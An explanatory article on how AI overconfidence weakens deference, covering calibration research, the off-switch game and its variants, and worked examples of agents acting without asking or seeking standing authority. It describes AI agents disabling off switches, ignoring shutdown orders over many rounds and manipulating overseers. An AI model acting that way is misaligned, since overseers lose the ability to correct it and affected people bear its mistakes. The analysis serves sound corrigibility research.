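# AI overconfidence and the pursuit of influence over human decisions

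## What does it mean for an AI to be overconfident relative to a human?

Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds actual reliability. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, and computer scientists now measure it in language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The subject has become more important as AI systems have begun to act on people's behalf, because an agent must repeatedly choose whether to act on its own judgment or leave the decision to a human.

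*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer who gives a coding agent a bug to fix and asks other agents, which run on the same underlying model, how likely the fix is to succeed. The agents estimate 72% before any code exists and 78% midway through the work. An agent that reviews the finished patch estimates 92%, and another that is told to look for bugs still estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

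Now suppose that the engineer had her own doubts, and that the coding agent had permission to install the patch without her. With an estimate of 92%, the agent would see little to gain by waiting for her. The claim under examination is that an AI that overrates its judgment relative to a human's will expect better results from deciding than from deferring. It then has a reason to defer less and to seek more say over what happens, even if its only aim is to serve the human.

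### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of being right. Suppose an AI makes 100 claims, each with 90% confidence. It is well calibrated if 90 of them are true, and overconfident by 20 points if only 70 are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measures overconfidence this way, as average confidence minus the share of correct answers.

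Subtracting accuracy from average confidence can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an AI makes 100 claims at 90% confidence, of which 70 are true, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 80 are true. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, so the difference is zero, although the AI was 20 points off in each group. Researchers therefore also report the expected calibration error, which groups claims by confidence and averages the size of the gap in each group. In this example it is 20 points. This measure does not show whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident.

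A well-calibrated AI can still be unable to tell which of its claims are wrong. If it gives every patch a 70% chance of being correct, and 70% of them are, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help an engineer decide which patches to check. An agent that has to choose which decisions to hand over also needs the ability to distinguish its correct claims from its incorrect ones, which researchers call discrimination.

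Researchers use an AI's "confidence" to mean the probability that the model's internals assign to an answer, the percentage it writes when asked, or the phrase it picks from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". These can disagree. Deference depends on the estimate that governs the agent's choice, and a stated percentage is only indirect evidence of that estimate. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that did business tasks by writing code and almost always reported success, whether its solution was the best available or plainly wrong. The paper's explanation is that training on code teaches an agent to treat the absence of errors as success, but a wrong business outcome, unlike broken code, usually produces no error message. The agent's reports might reflect a high estimate of success, or they might be a habit with no estimate behind it.

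### Three ways to be too sure

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separated three errors that psychologists had been studying under one name. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her performance. If she thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself. Overprecision is excessive certainty that a belief is accurate. For example, when researchers ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answers to questions such as how long the Nile is, fewer than half of the ranges do.

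All three apply to the coding agent. The 92% it gave a patch that failed looks like overestimation, though a single failure cannot prove it. The agent overplaces itself if it ranks its own view of the patch above the engineer's when hers is better. It is overprecise if it has seen little evidence of how much risk she will accept but still works with a narrow estimate, even if the middle of that estimate is about right. Overprecision matters for deference because an AI with a narrow estimate of what someone wants expects to learn little by asking.

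Tests that use the question "how sure are you of this answer?" cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision, because being too certain of an answer is then the same as overrating one's chance of being right. Michael and colleagues note that this applies to their own study. Testing for overplacement requires a comparison with somebody else, and Moore and Healy found that only about 5% of empirical studies of overconfidence had examined it.

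Overestimation does not imply overplacement. In people, the two tend to move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy explain that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everybody else's, so their guesses about others stay closer to their prior expectations. Suppose a student expects everyone to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone scores 2. From her impression of how it went, she might lower her guess about herself to 3 and her guess about the others only to 4. She has overestimated her score but still places herself below the class. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 8, the same reasoning might lead her to guess 7 for herself and 6 for the others, so she underestimates her score and wrongly thinks she did better than the class.

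If AI systems behaved this way, they would be most prone to rank themselves above humans on routine tasks, not on the hard tasks where Michael and colleagues found models most overconfident. It is unclear whether they do. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had three models from 2024 answer questions and estimate their scores while playing an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models were more confident as the expert and less confident as the layman, but about equally accurate, so their confidence followed a stereotype. However, each model was playing these people itself, so the results do not show how it would rank itself against a real person.

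### Why the human belongs in the comparison

An AI is overconfident relative to a human when it overrates its own judgment compared with the human's, by overrating itself, underrating the human, or both. An AI can be overconfident in this sense without being overconfident in the ordinary sense, and the reverse is also possible.

Suppose an AI expects to be right 95% of the time on some kind of decision but is right 85% of the time, and the engineer it works with is right 70% of the time. The AI is overconfident but still the better judge, so on accuracy alone it should decide. Now suppose another AI correctly expects to be right 80% of the time, but thinks the engineer is right 65% of the time when she is right 90% of the time. This AI would pass a calibration test, yet it keeps decisions it should hand over to her, and makes ten more mistakes in every hundred than she would have made.

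An AI's error about its own accuracy therefore does harm when it makes the AI wrong about whether it or the human is more accurate, which happens most easily when the two are close. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that people were about as accurate as the more advanced of five models on a set of reasoning problems, and far less overconfident. In such a case, an AI that trusts its own confidence estimate will conclude that it is clearly more accurate than the human, when the two are about equal.

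Whether the agent or the engineer has better judgment also depends on the question. The engineer may know that a customer relies on the behaviour the patch removes. An agent that correctly considers itself the better programmer can still be overconfident if it assumes it is also the better judge of whether to merge the patch.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested whether models favour human experts or algorithms. They showed models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, where one source was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and asked them to bet on one of the two. Most of the models in the original 2024 experiment leaned towards the algorithm, often when the human had the better record. When the researchers repeated the test in January 2026, newer models picked the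 more accurate source much more reliably, though they still showed a statistically borderline lean towards the algorithm. Underrating people therefore does not seem to be a fixed trait of language models. The algorithm was also a third party, so the experiment did not test how models weigh their own judgment against a person's.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) offers more direct evidence. The researchers gave six models identical answers to assess, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answers were presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers elicited it. Because the answers were identical, this bias depends only on whose answer it appears to be. The models were better calibrated on answers attributed to the user, which suggests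 that they were overrating themselves more than underrating the user. The models were fairly small, and the experiment compared answers rather than judges, so it does not show that a model would trust itself over a particular human with a known record.

### Deference, influence and influence-seeking

Deference is leaving a decision to someone else and acting as they decide. AI agents choose whether to defer far more often than their occasional requests for approval suggest. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that every time an agent calls a tool or commits a change, it has chosen to proceed rather than ask.

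Influence is how much a party's judgment affects what is finally done. A party can defer to others and still have influence. For example, a coding agent that asks before every change can have enormous influence if the engineer approves its patches without reading them.

Influence-seeking is acting to raise that weight. The coding agent could do it by installing the patch without asking, by getting standing permission for later patches, or by talking the engineer out of her doubts. Influence-seeking isn't wrong by definition. An agent that shows her a test result she had missed is also trying to give its judgment more weight, and she would presumably want it to. It becomes a problem when the agent overestimates how much weight its judgment deserves.

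Writers on AI risk often use the word "influence" in a darker sense. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, as corrupt bureaucrats or growth-obsessed companies do. Christiano argues that training might produce such patterns by accident, because a system seeking influence for almost any purpose would have reason to perform well in training. That influence serves some end other than the one people intended, whereas in the claim discussed here, the AI seeks influence only as a means to good decisions for the human.

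In principle, one can tell the two apart by correcting the AI's beliefs. If the AI seeks influence only for the sake of good decisions, it should hand the decision back once it sees convincing evidence that the engineer is the better judge. An AI that wants power for other ends would still want it after seeing that evidence, though it might lose a justification for seeking it. In practice this may be hard to check, since both kinds would make themselves useful and argue for more room to act. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between alignment and calibration: a model can follow its intended policy and be overconfident in wrong answers, or predict the consequences of its actions accurately and ignore what people prefer.

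### The assistance game

The effect of overconfidence is easier to study by itself when the AI has no goals of its own. The standard setting for this is called an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gave an influential formulation, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff. That payoff is the human's, and only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of possible payoffs and narrows them by watching what the human does. Researchers still use the framework. For example, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends it to pairs who interact repeatedly.

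*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI assistant in the video game Minecraft. A person sets out to build a house, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each mistake. In one episode, the assistant builds the walls too tall. The person breaks a single block, and the assistant works out the intended height and removes the rest of the excess. An assistant with the same goal of helping, but too sure of its guess about the plan, might have treated the broken block as a mistake and put it back.

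Because the AI and the human share a payoff, their aims don't conflict, so any reluctance to defer must come from the AI's beliefs about the human's wishes or competence. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an assistant's incentive to defer comes from just two things, its uncertainty about what the human prefers and its assumption that the human is good at choosing accordingly. Results about this ideal assistant may not describe commercial ones. Laidlaw and colleagues present the framework as an alternative to the usual training of chatbots on human ratings, which they think discourages an assistant from asking clarifying questions.

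### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that overconfidence weakens deference in theory is about idealised agents, and it can be proved or disproved mathematically once the assumptions are fixed. To find out whether current models are overconfident, researchers need to compare the models' confidence with how often they are right, and do the same for the human if the question is relative overconfidence. Testing whether overconfidence causes models to seek influence requires experiments that change a model's confidence, hold everything else constant and observe how its behaviour changes.

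DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated how accurate eight models judged themselves to be and how accurate each had to be before it would act without a human, and found that the two were largely independent. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, in effect rated itself 97% accurate when no model in the study averaged above 80%, yet it was among the most willing to hand decisions over. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was nearly right, but it tended to act alone on odds only slightly better than even. An agent's willingness to act alone also depends on how it weighs the harm of a mistake against the inconvenience of bothering someone, so an agent that never asks may have a fair idea of its own accuracy but give little weight to being wrong.

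## When should a rational assistant leave a decision to a human?

An assistant that wants only what the engineer wants must still decide when to ask her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced this problem to a game with one action so they could calculate when asking is worthwhile. Later researchers have mostly kept the game and changed its assumptions about how people make mistakes and what is lost by asking them.

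### The off-switch game

The players are a human and an AI, and the AI is considering one action, such as installing a patch. The action has some value U to the human, which is positive if she is better off with it and negative if she is worse off. As in other assistance games, only she knows this value, and she can't describe her preferences well enough to pass it on. The AI moves first and has three options:

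- It can act at once, which gives the human U. Disabling the off switch counts as this move, and so does any other way of bypassing her.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She gets U if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches the AI off.

The AI picks whichever move has the highest expected value for her. Let π(U) be the probability that she lets an action worth U go ahead, and let E stand for an average over the AI's beliefs about U. Asking is then worth E[π(U)U]. Without asking, the AI can expect E[U] if it acts or 0 if it switches itself off, and it would take the larger. The difference is its incentive to defer:

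Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

If Δ is positive, the AI leaves the decision to the human. If Δ is negative, it acts when it expects the action to be good and switches itself off when it expects the action to be bad.

Asking has value only because the human's choice depends on U. Suppose the off switch instead tripped at random 30% of the time, however good the action was. Waiting would then be worth 70% of E[U]. Acting would be better if E[U] were positive, and switching off would be better if it were negative, so the AI would have no reason to leave the switch working. In 2015, Soares and colleagues posed the problem of getting an AI to accept shutdown, but they could at best make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the AI a reason to keep the switch by having it treat the human's decision as evidence about U.

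### Why asking a rational human never loses

A rational human in this game allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. If the action is good, asking her therefore gives U, the same as acting at once, while switching off gives 0. If the action is bad, asking gives 0, the same as switching off, while acting gives a loss. Asking is at least as good as either alternative whatever the AI believes, so Δ cannot be negative. It is strictly positive if the AI gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

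This reasoning holds even for an AI that is very confident in its action, but its incentive to ask is small. An AI that would otherwise act gains from asking only when the human stops a harmful action, so Δ equals the probability that the action is harmful multiplied by the average harm if it is. That product shrinks towards zero as the AI becomes more certain that the action is good. A completely certain AI neither gains nor loses by asking a rational human, but if the human might wrongly overrule it, it will expect asking to do more harm than good.

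Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good about the value of information. Good showed that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. The evidence either leaves her choice unchanged or leads her to one she expects to be better. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is free evidence about whether U is positive. Good's theorem holds only under certain conditions, and an AI that doesn't meet them might not value learning at all.

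The proof also assumes that the human is the AI's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. A coding agent could often do something similar by reading the engineer's past reviews. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on how well calibrated the AI is and where else it can get its information.

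### A hotel booking

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small amount of human error can undo the result, using an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In Russell's version, Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

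Neth makes Rob more confident. The value now lies anywhere from −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure Alice would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking gives a 90% chance of a booking worth 45 on average, or 40.5 overall. Asking is worth 0.5 more because there is a 10% chance that Alice would dislike the hotel, in which case her refusal would prevent an average harm of 5.

Now suppose that Alice's answer misleads Rob with probability ε. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying about what she wants, even to herself. With probability ε she appears to refuse a hotel she would like or to accept one she would dislike. Asking is then worth

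0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

When Alice's error rate ε exceeds about 1.2%, asking is worth less than 40, the value of booking at once, so Rob books without asking. In Russell's version, by the same calculation, Rob asks unless Alice's answers mislead him more than about 31% of the time. The confident Rob tolerates so little error because he thinks Alice is nine times as likely to like the hotel as not, and because a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average while a correct one saves only 5.

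Neth explains that Rob can refuse free information without violating Good's theorem because deferring involves more than learning. Suppose ε is 2% and Alice appears to say no. Rob was so sure beforehand that there is still about a 16% chance she would like the hotel. A 16% chance of gaining 45 outweighs an 84% chance of losing 5, so Rob would still want to book. However, an AI that proposes an action in the off-switch game has to accept the answer. If Rob could hear Alice out and then do as it pleased, listening would be worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book whatever she said. The value of information therefore gives an AI a reason to listen to a human, but no reason to obey a refusal that wouldn't change its mind.

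Neth argues that the problem does not depend on the 1.2% error rate, because at any error rate above zero, Rob stops asking once he is confident enough. One could still object that Rob is right not to ask. If his beliefs are reasonable, Alice does better on average with an assistant that books the hotel than with one that sometimes takes a garbled "yes" for a "no". Neth accepts this but points out that it now matters whether Rob's beliefs are reasonable. The off-switch game was appealing partly because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, since an uncertain AI would defer anyway. An AI with almost any starting beliefs will ask an infallible human, but if she is slightly fallible, whether it asks depends on those beliefs, and they may be as hard to get right as the preferences.

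### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not expect people to be infallible. Their example is an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car's objective is clear, which is to drive there safely. The toddler could hardly tell whether something was wrong with the driving, let alone respond sensibly, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

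To study cases between the toddler and the perfectly rational adult, they used a noisily rational human, who usually chooses the better option and errs more often when less is at stake. The probability that she lets an action go ahead is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows she comes closer to tossing a coin. She allows an action worth β about 73% of the time and an action worth 3β about 95% of the time.

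They also assumed that the AI's beliefs about U follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean is the AI's best guess at the action's value, and the standard deviation is its uncertainty. The incentive to defer then becomes

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(correction)

A correction happens when the human overrides the AI's best guess, by stopping an action it expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad. The AI would expect to lose |μ| Pr(correction) if the human's corrections were unrelated to the action's value.

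The AI weighs that loss against σ²E[π′], the benefit of her corrections not being random. Here π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely she is to allow an action if it is slightly better. Its average over the AI's beliefs, E[π′], measures how closely her choices follow the action's value. This average falls towards zero if she chooses almost at random, and it is also low if she gives nearly the same answer every time. The AI multiplies it by σ² because a responsive human is more useful to an AI whose best guess could be far off.

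For example, suppose that β is 1 and the AI expects the action to be worth 1. If the standard deviation of its estimate is 2, then σ²E[π′] is about 0.562 and |μ| Pr(correction) is about 0.352, so the AI gains 0.210 by asking. If the standard deviation is 1, the figures are 0.178 and 0.303, so the AI would lose 0.125 by asking and acts alone, even though its best guess is the same and the human is no worse a judge. The calculation is the same whether or not the AI's narrower estimate is justified, so overconfidence can lead it to act without asking.

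The toddler's car is an extreme case, with a very small σ and a very large β. By contrast, an AI whose best guess of an action's value is exactly zero always prefers to ask a noisily rational human, because it expects to lose nothing from her corrections and she is at least somewhat more likely to allow good actions than bad ones.

### How uncertain should the assistant be?

Uncertainty makes an AI more willing to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether a designer should therefore add as much of it as possible, using a model in which she builds an assistant for a customer she has never met. She knows roughly how much customers in general value the action, and the assistant will also get a noisy estimate from the particular customer it serves. She can make the assistant more uncertain by programming it to believe that this estimate is noisier than it is.

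The change does strengthen the assistant's incentive to wait for approval. But the assistant is most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty equals the true posterior uncertainty, meaning the uncertainty that remains after weighing the available evidence properly. An assistant that thinks the customer's estimate is mostly noise ignores good information about what she wants, and it defers to a fallible person on decisions it could have made better itself.

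The loss grows when the assistant has many possible actions, because it must then decide which action to propose as well as whether to propose one, and it needs a fairly good idea of the customer's preferences to choose well. The researchers infer that incentives for oversight will be harder to maintain as AI systems make more complex decisions. In their summary, an agent that is overconfident about the value of its actions "will be difficult to correct", and one that is underconfident "will be ineffective".

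This makes calibration a better target than humility. But the model covers a single decision for which the correct level of uncertainty is known. The designer of a real system doesn't know the correct level and may get it wrong, so she has to consider which error would be worse. An assistant that asks too often wastes people's time, which they will notice, while one that asks too rarely might do something irreversible before anyone finds out.

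### Other models of human error

Assuming a bell curve and a noisily rational human simplifies the mathematics, but real beliefs and mistakes may not fit those assumptions. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allowed the AI's beliefs to follow any probability distribution. They represented a fallible human as a rational person whose preferences are sometimes reversed, so that with some probability she pursues the opposite of what is good for her. This covers every mistake she could make, because she has only two options and a mistake always means choosing the worse one.

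The AI's choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each of those two cases. The formula in their proof implies that the AI should act without asking if the gains it expects to lose through mistaken vetoes exceed the losses it expects to avoid through correct ones. In Neth's hotel example, that means comparing 0.9 × ε × 45 with 0.1 × (1 − ε) × 5, which gives the same threshold of about 1.2%.

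This version has the advantage of allowing the human to be better at approving good actions than at refusing bad ones, or the reverse. An engineer who approves every patch lets through the bad ones along with the good, so asking her is worth no more or less than installing the patch without asking. An AI has a reason to ask her only if it expects her to refuse some of the bad ones.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that it is counterintuitive to model human error as a person minimising her own utility. They also point out that the AI in that game never learns what the human prefers. In their version, she first sends the AI a set of comparisons between pairs of options, for example that she prefers a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The AI uses these to estimate how much she likes her current recipe and how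 much she would like a new one, then decides whether to switch, keep the current recipe, or ask her.

They modelled her mistakes in two ways. In one, random noise affects how she values each option, so she mixes up options that are nearly equal, much as a noisily rational human does. In the other, she cannot distinguish options whose values differ by less than some threshold, but she makes no other mistakes.

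The original paper's main conclusions still hold. If the human is rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives, whether or not the AI is uncertain. If her choices are noisy, asking is never the best move for an AI that has no uncertainty about what she wants. For an uncertain AI, it depends on how noisy her choices are and how uncertain the AI is. Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deferring to a noisy human. If her only limitation is that she cannot distinguish close options, an AI without uncertainty avoids asking her about those but has no reason to avoid asking about others. Benavoli and colleagues add that an AI without uncertainty behaves this way even if its fixed estimate is wrong.

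They also ran 1,000 simulations in which an AI received 30 noisy comparisons and estimated the human's preferences by four different methods. An AI that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, which follows directly from the theorem. The three methods that kept track of uncertainty led to similar decisions, although two of them used fairly rough approximations. This suggests that an assistant may not need a perfect estimate of its uncertainty to know when to defer.

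The researchers conclude that designers should not estimate what people want using neural networks that give only a single prediction. This does not rule out networks that represent uncertainty about people's preferences, but uncertainty about other things is not enough. For example, a coding agent could be uncertain whether its patch will compile and still assume that the engineer wants the feature.

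In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same three researchers show that an AI can also mistake indecision for incompetence. Suppose someone has to choose between two answers from a chatbot, one more accurate and the other kinder. If she can't rank accuracy against kindness, she might pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. An AI that assumes she has a single consistent ranking will treat the reversal as an error and conclude that she is less reliable than she is. By the logic of the off-switch game, it then has less reason to defer to her. Developers commonly train language models on preferences collected by making people choose between two answers, with no option to call them incomparable.

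### When asking has a cost

So far, we have assumed that asking has no downside except the risk of a wrong answer. In practice, the human has to stop what she is doing, understand the proposal and think about it, while the AI waits. Even a small loss from this interruption and delay can matter, because a confident AI gains little by asking. With an infallible Alice, the confident Rob gains only 0.5 by asking about a booking worth 40, so any loss above 0.5 would stop Rob from asking. The less certain Rob in Russell's version would accept a loss of up to 8. An AI with no uncertainty gains nothing by asking even a perfectly rational human, and Benavoli and colleagues show that any loss at all will lead it never to ask.

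*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a numerical example. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf when its sensors detect that a bracket is giving way. Asking the operator causes a loss of 100. Going ahead causes an average loss of 840 if she cares enough about safety, but the robot does not know whether she does. If she will treat its question as a warning and step in, asking is better than going ahead when the probability that she cares that much exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. If stepping in also causes a loss, the robot subtracts that loss from the 840, which raises the threshold.

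Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, argue that burdens like these make it unreasonable to expect an ideal assistant to ask every time. "CIRL" is an older name for assistance games, and an AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether it should switch off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would need so much attention that it would be practically useless. The robot's best policy is to take some actions without asking, even though it is unsure of their value.

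These problems are harder to avoid when the AI proposes long plans. People make more mistakes when they evaluate plans with many steps, and an AI that knows this has more reason to disregard their answers. Freedman and Gleave suggest having people approve small, simple actions one at a time, which they can judge more accurately. But then the number of questions grows in proportion to the length of the task, and either frequent errors or frequent questions can be enough to make the AI act alone. A commenter on their post added that small actions are not always easy to judge. For example, nobody could tell whether a plan was safe by approving each bit that an AI sends over an internet connection.

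Freedman and Gleave also found that an AI might ignore a shutdown order when the game has many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1, and the AI does not know which is which. It proposes the bad action in the first round, and the human tells it to switch off. In the original game, it would comply because it would have nothing else to propose. With 99 rounds left, it does better by staying on and proposing the other action. They could restore obedience in this example by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "switch off", so that "switch off" would mean she wanted neither action.

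In most of these cases the AI still avoids the particular thing the human rejected, and Freedman and Gleave think this could prevent the worst outcomes even where strict obedience fails. In a comment on the post, Gleave argued that strict obedience might not be desirable, because an assistant that asks only when truly uncertain seemed preferable to one that asks before every minor action, provided its uncertainty is calibrated.

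## How does overconfidence give an AI reason to seek influence?

An overconfident AI may wrongly conclude that asking a human before acting isn't worthwhile, because it underestimates the harm she might prevent. This can happen when she might wrongly refuse or when asking takes time or other resources. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if asking takes no resources, even a very confident AI expects to gain nothing by bypassing a human it believes to be infallible.

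The examples below use invented numbers. They illustrate how the incentive works and do not describe any real system.

### A rare loss

Suppose a coding agent is considering a change to a company's database. The change has a 99% chance of working, which is worth 10 to the company, and a 1% chance of destroying records, which is a loss of 500. The engineer who reviews such changes judges them well, but 5% of the time she refuses a good one or approves a bad one.

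Making the change without asking is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500, or 4.9 on average. The agent should ask, because the company then gets 95% of the good changes and 5% of the bad ones, which is worth 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 500, or about 9.16.

Now suppose the agent puts the chance of a loss at 0.01% instead of 1%. It values acting at 9.95 and asking at 9.50, so it makes the change without asking. On average, this leaves the company about 4.3 worse off than if the agent had asked.

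The agent correctly expects the engineer's mistaken refusals to lose the company about 0.5, but it underestimates how much her correct refusals save. They prevent an average loss of 4.75, and the agent thinks they prevent a loss of about 0.05.

An ordinary calibration test could easily miss this error, because 99% and 99.99% are less than one percentage point apart. Experience might not reveal it either. If the true chance of a loss is 1%, the agent could make 100 such changes and have about a 37% chance of seeing no loss. But because the agent asks only if it puts the chance of a loss above roughly 1 in 950, it would ask if it were 99% confident and not if it were 99.99% confident.

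*The Veto Variable* considers a more extreme agent, which places no value on human corrections. Such an agent might calculate that manipulating its overseers would serve its goal, when doing so would actually harm the goal because the overseers would stop catching its mistakes. The paper calls this "an overconfidence failure, not a specification one", because the agent can have the right goal and still undervalue oversight.

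### Influence as a weight

In many decisions, the human and the AI both contribute, and the question is how much each one's judgment should count. Suppose the agent and the engineer each estimate how many days a project will take, and the company plans for a weighted average of the two. The agent's weight, w, is then a direct measure of its influence. Assume that each party's errors average out to zero, that their errors are unrelated, and that the company's loss is the square of the error in the plan. If the variance of the agent's errors is a and the variance of the engineer's is h, the expected loss is

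L(w) = w²a + (1 − w)²h

and the weight that minimises it is

w* = h / (a + h)

This is the simplest case of a rule for combining forecasts that Bates and Granger published in 1969. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains that combining forecasts with the best weights gives an error variance no greater than that of the best individual forecast.

If both variances are 1, the agent and the engineer are each typically off by about a day. The best weight is one half, and the expected loss is 0.5, half the loss from relying on either one alone. If the agent instead believes its own variance is 0.25, meaning it is typically off by half a day, it calculates that its weight should be 0.8. It expects raising its weight from 0.5 to 0.8 to reduce the loss from 0.3125 to 0.2, but the true expected loss rises from 0.5 to 0.68.

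The agent would therefore be willing to have the company spend up to 0.1125 per decision to give it influence, even though that influence makes the decisions worse. The company would lose 0.18 per decision from worse plans, plus whatever it spent on the change.

In general, the most the agent would give up to move from a weight of w₀ to its preferred weight w* is (a + h)(w* − w₀)², where a and h are the variances it believes in. Because the change in weight is squared, slight overconfidence has little effect on a single decision. An agent that believes its variance is 0.9 would choose a weight of about 0.53 and give up at most 0.0013 to get it.

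This changes if the agent can gain lasting authority by accepting a one-time loss. For authority over 100 decisions, the agent that believes its variance is 0.25 would accept a loss of up to 11.25, and the plans would be worse by 18 in total. Even the slightly overconfident agent would accept a loss of about 13 for authority over 10,000 decisions. A loss that would deter an AI from overriding someone once may not deter it from seeking permanent permission, especially if it makes the same kind of decision for many people.

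Lasting authority also gives the agent more chances to discover its mistake. It expects an average squared error of 0.2 and gets 0.68, a difference that would probably be obvious after a couple of dozen projects. But to learn from this, the agent has to see the results and attribute them to its own estimates rather than to bad luck. In the database example, by contrast, the agent could go for a long time without seeing anything wrong.

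The engineer and the agent share a goal, but they would value the agent's influence differently. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that shared payoffs are not enough to justify delegating every decision to an agent. The human must also "totally trust" its beliefs, which means that whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she also expects it to be at least that amount. An engineer who knew the true odds of the database change would not meet this condition, because she would still expect a gain of 4.9 after learning that the agent expected 9.95.

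The economics paper *Disagreement and the Allocation of Control* (Van den Steen, 2010) analyses this kind of dispute between people who start with different beliefs about the right course of action. Each person values control because they believe their own decisions are better, and they value it more when they disagree more. If the engineer made the agent's mistake in reverse, each of them would give up as much as 0.1125 to move the weight in their own favour. Their efforts might cancel out and leave the weight at one half, in which case the company would lose what both gave up and gain nothing.

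People will also pay for control that has no value. Sloof and von Siemens, in *Illusion of Control and the Pursuit of Authority*, let participants pay to choose between two tasks but gave them no information that would help them choose. Participants paid more if they irrationally believed that choosing for themselves would make them more likely to get the task they preferred. At least in humans, then, a false belief about one's own judgment can accompany a willingness to pay for authority.

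### Overrating oneself and underrating the human

The best weight depends only on the ratio of the two variances, so an agent that correctly puts its own variance at 1 but believes the engineer's is 4 will also choose a weight of 0.8, and the plans will be just as bad. If the agent underestimates both variances by the same factor, its weight stays at one half, and it has no reason to seek more. The table shows what the agent would do under different beliefs when both true variances are 1 and its weight starts at one half.

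| Agent's belief | Its variance | Engineer's variance | Weight it chooses | Most it would pay per decision | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Overrates itself | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1125 | 0.68 |
| Underrates the engineer | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Overrates both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Underrates itself | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

An agent that overrates itself and one that underrates the engineer give the same weight to her judgment relative to their own, but the second would give up four times as much to gain influence, because it thinks her errors are doing serious damage to the plans. The first thinks the plans are already fairly good. A low opinion of people could therefore be the stronger motive for seeking influence, even in an AI that is perfectly calibrated about its own answers.

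In the database example, too, an agent that knows the true chance of a loss is 1% will still act alone if it believes the engineer is wrong more than about 34% of the time, because it then expects her mistakes to lose more than her correct refusals save.

If the agent is instead underconfident and believes its own variance is 4, it reduces its weight to 0.2 and would even sacrifice something to give influence away. The plans are as bad as when it was overconfident, because the company now gives too little weight to the agent's information rather than to the engineer's.

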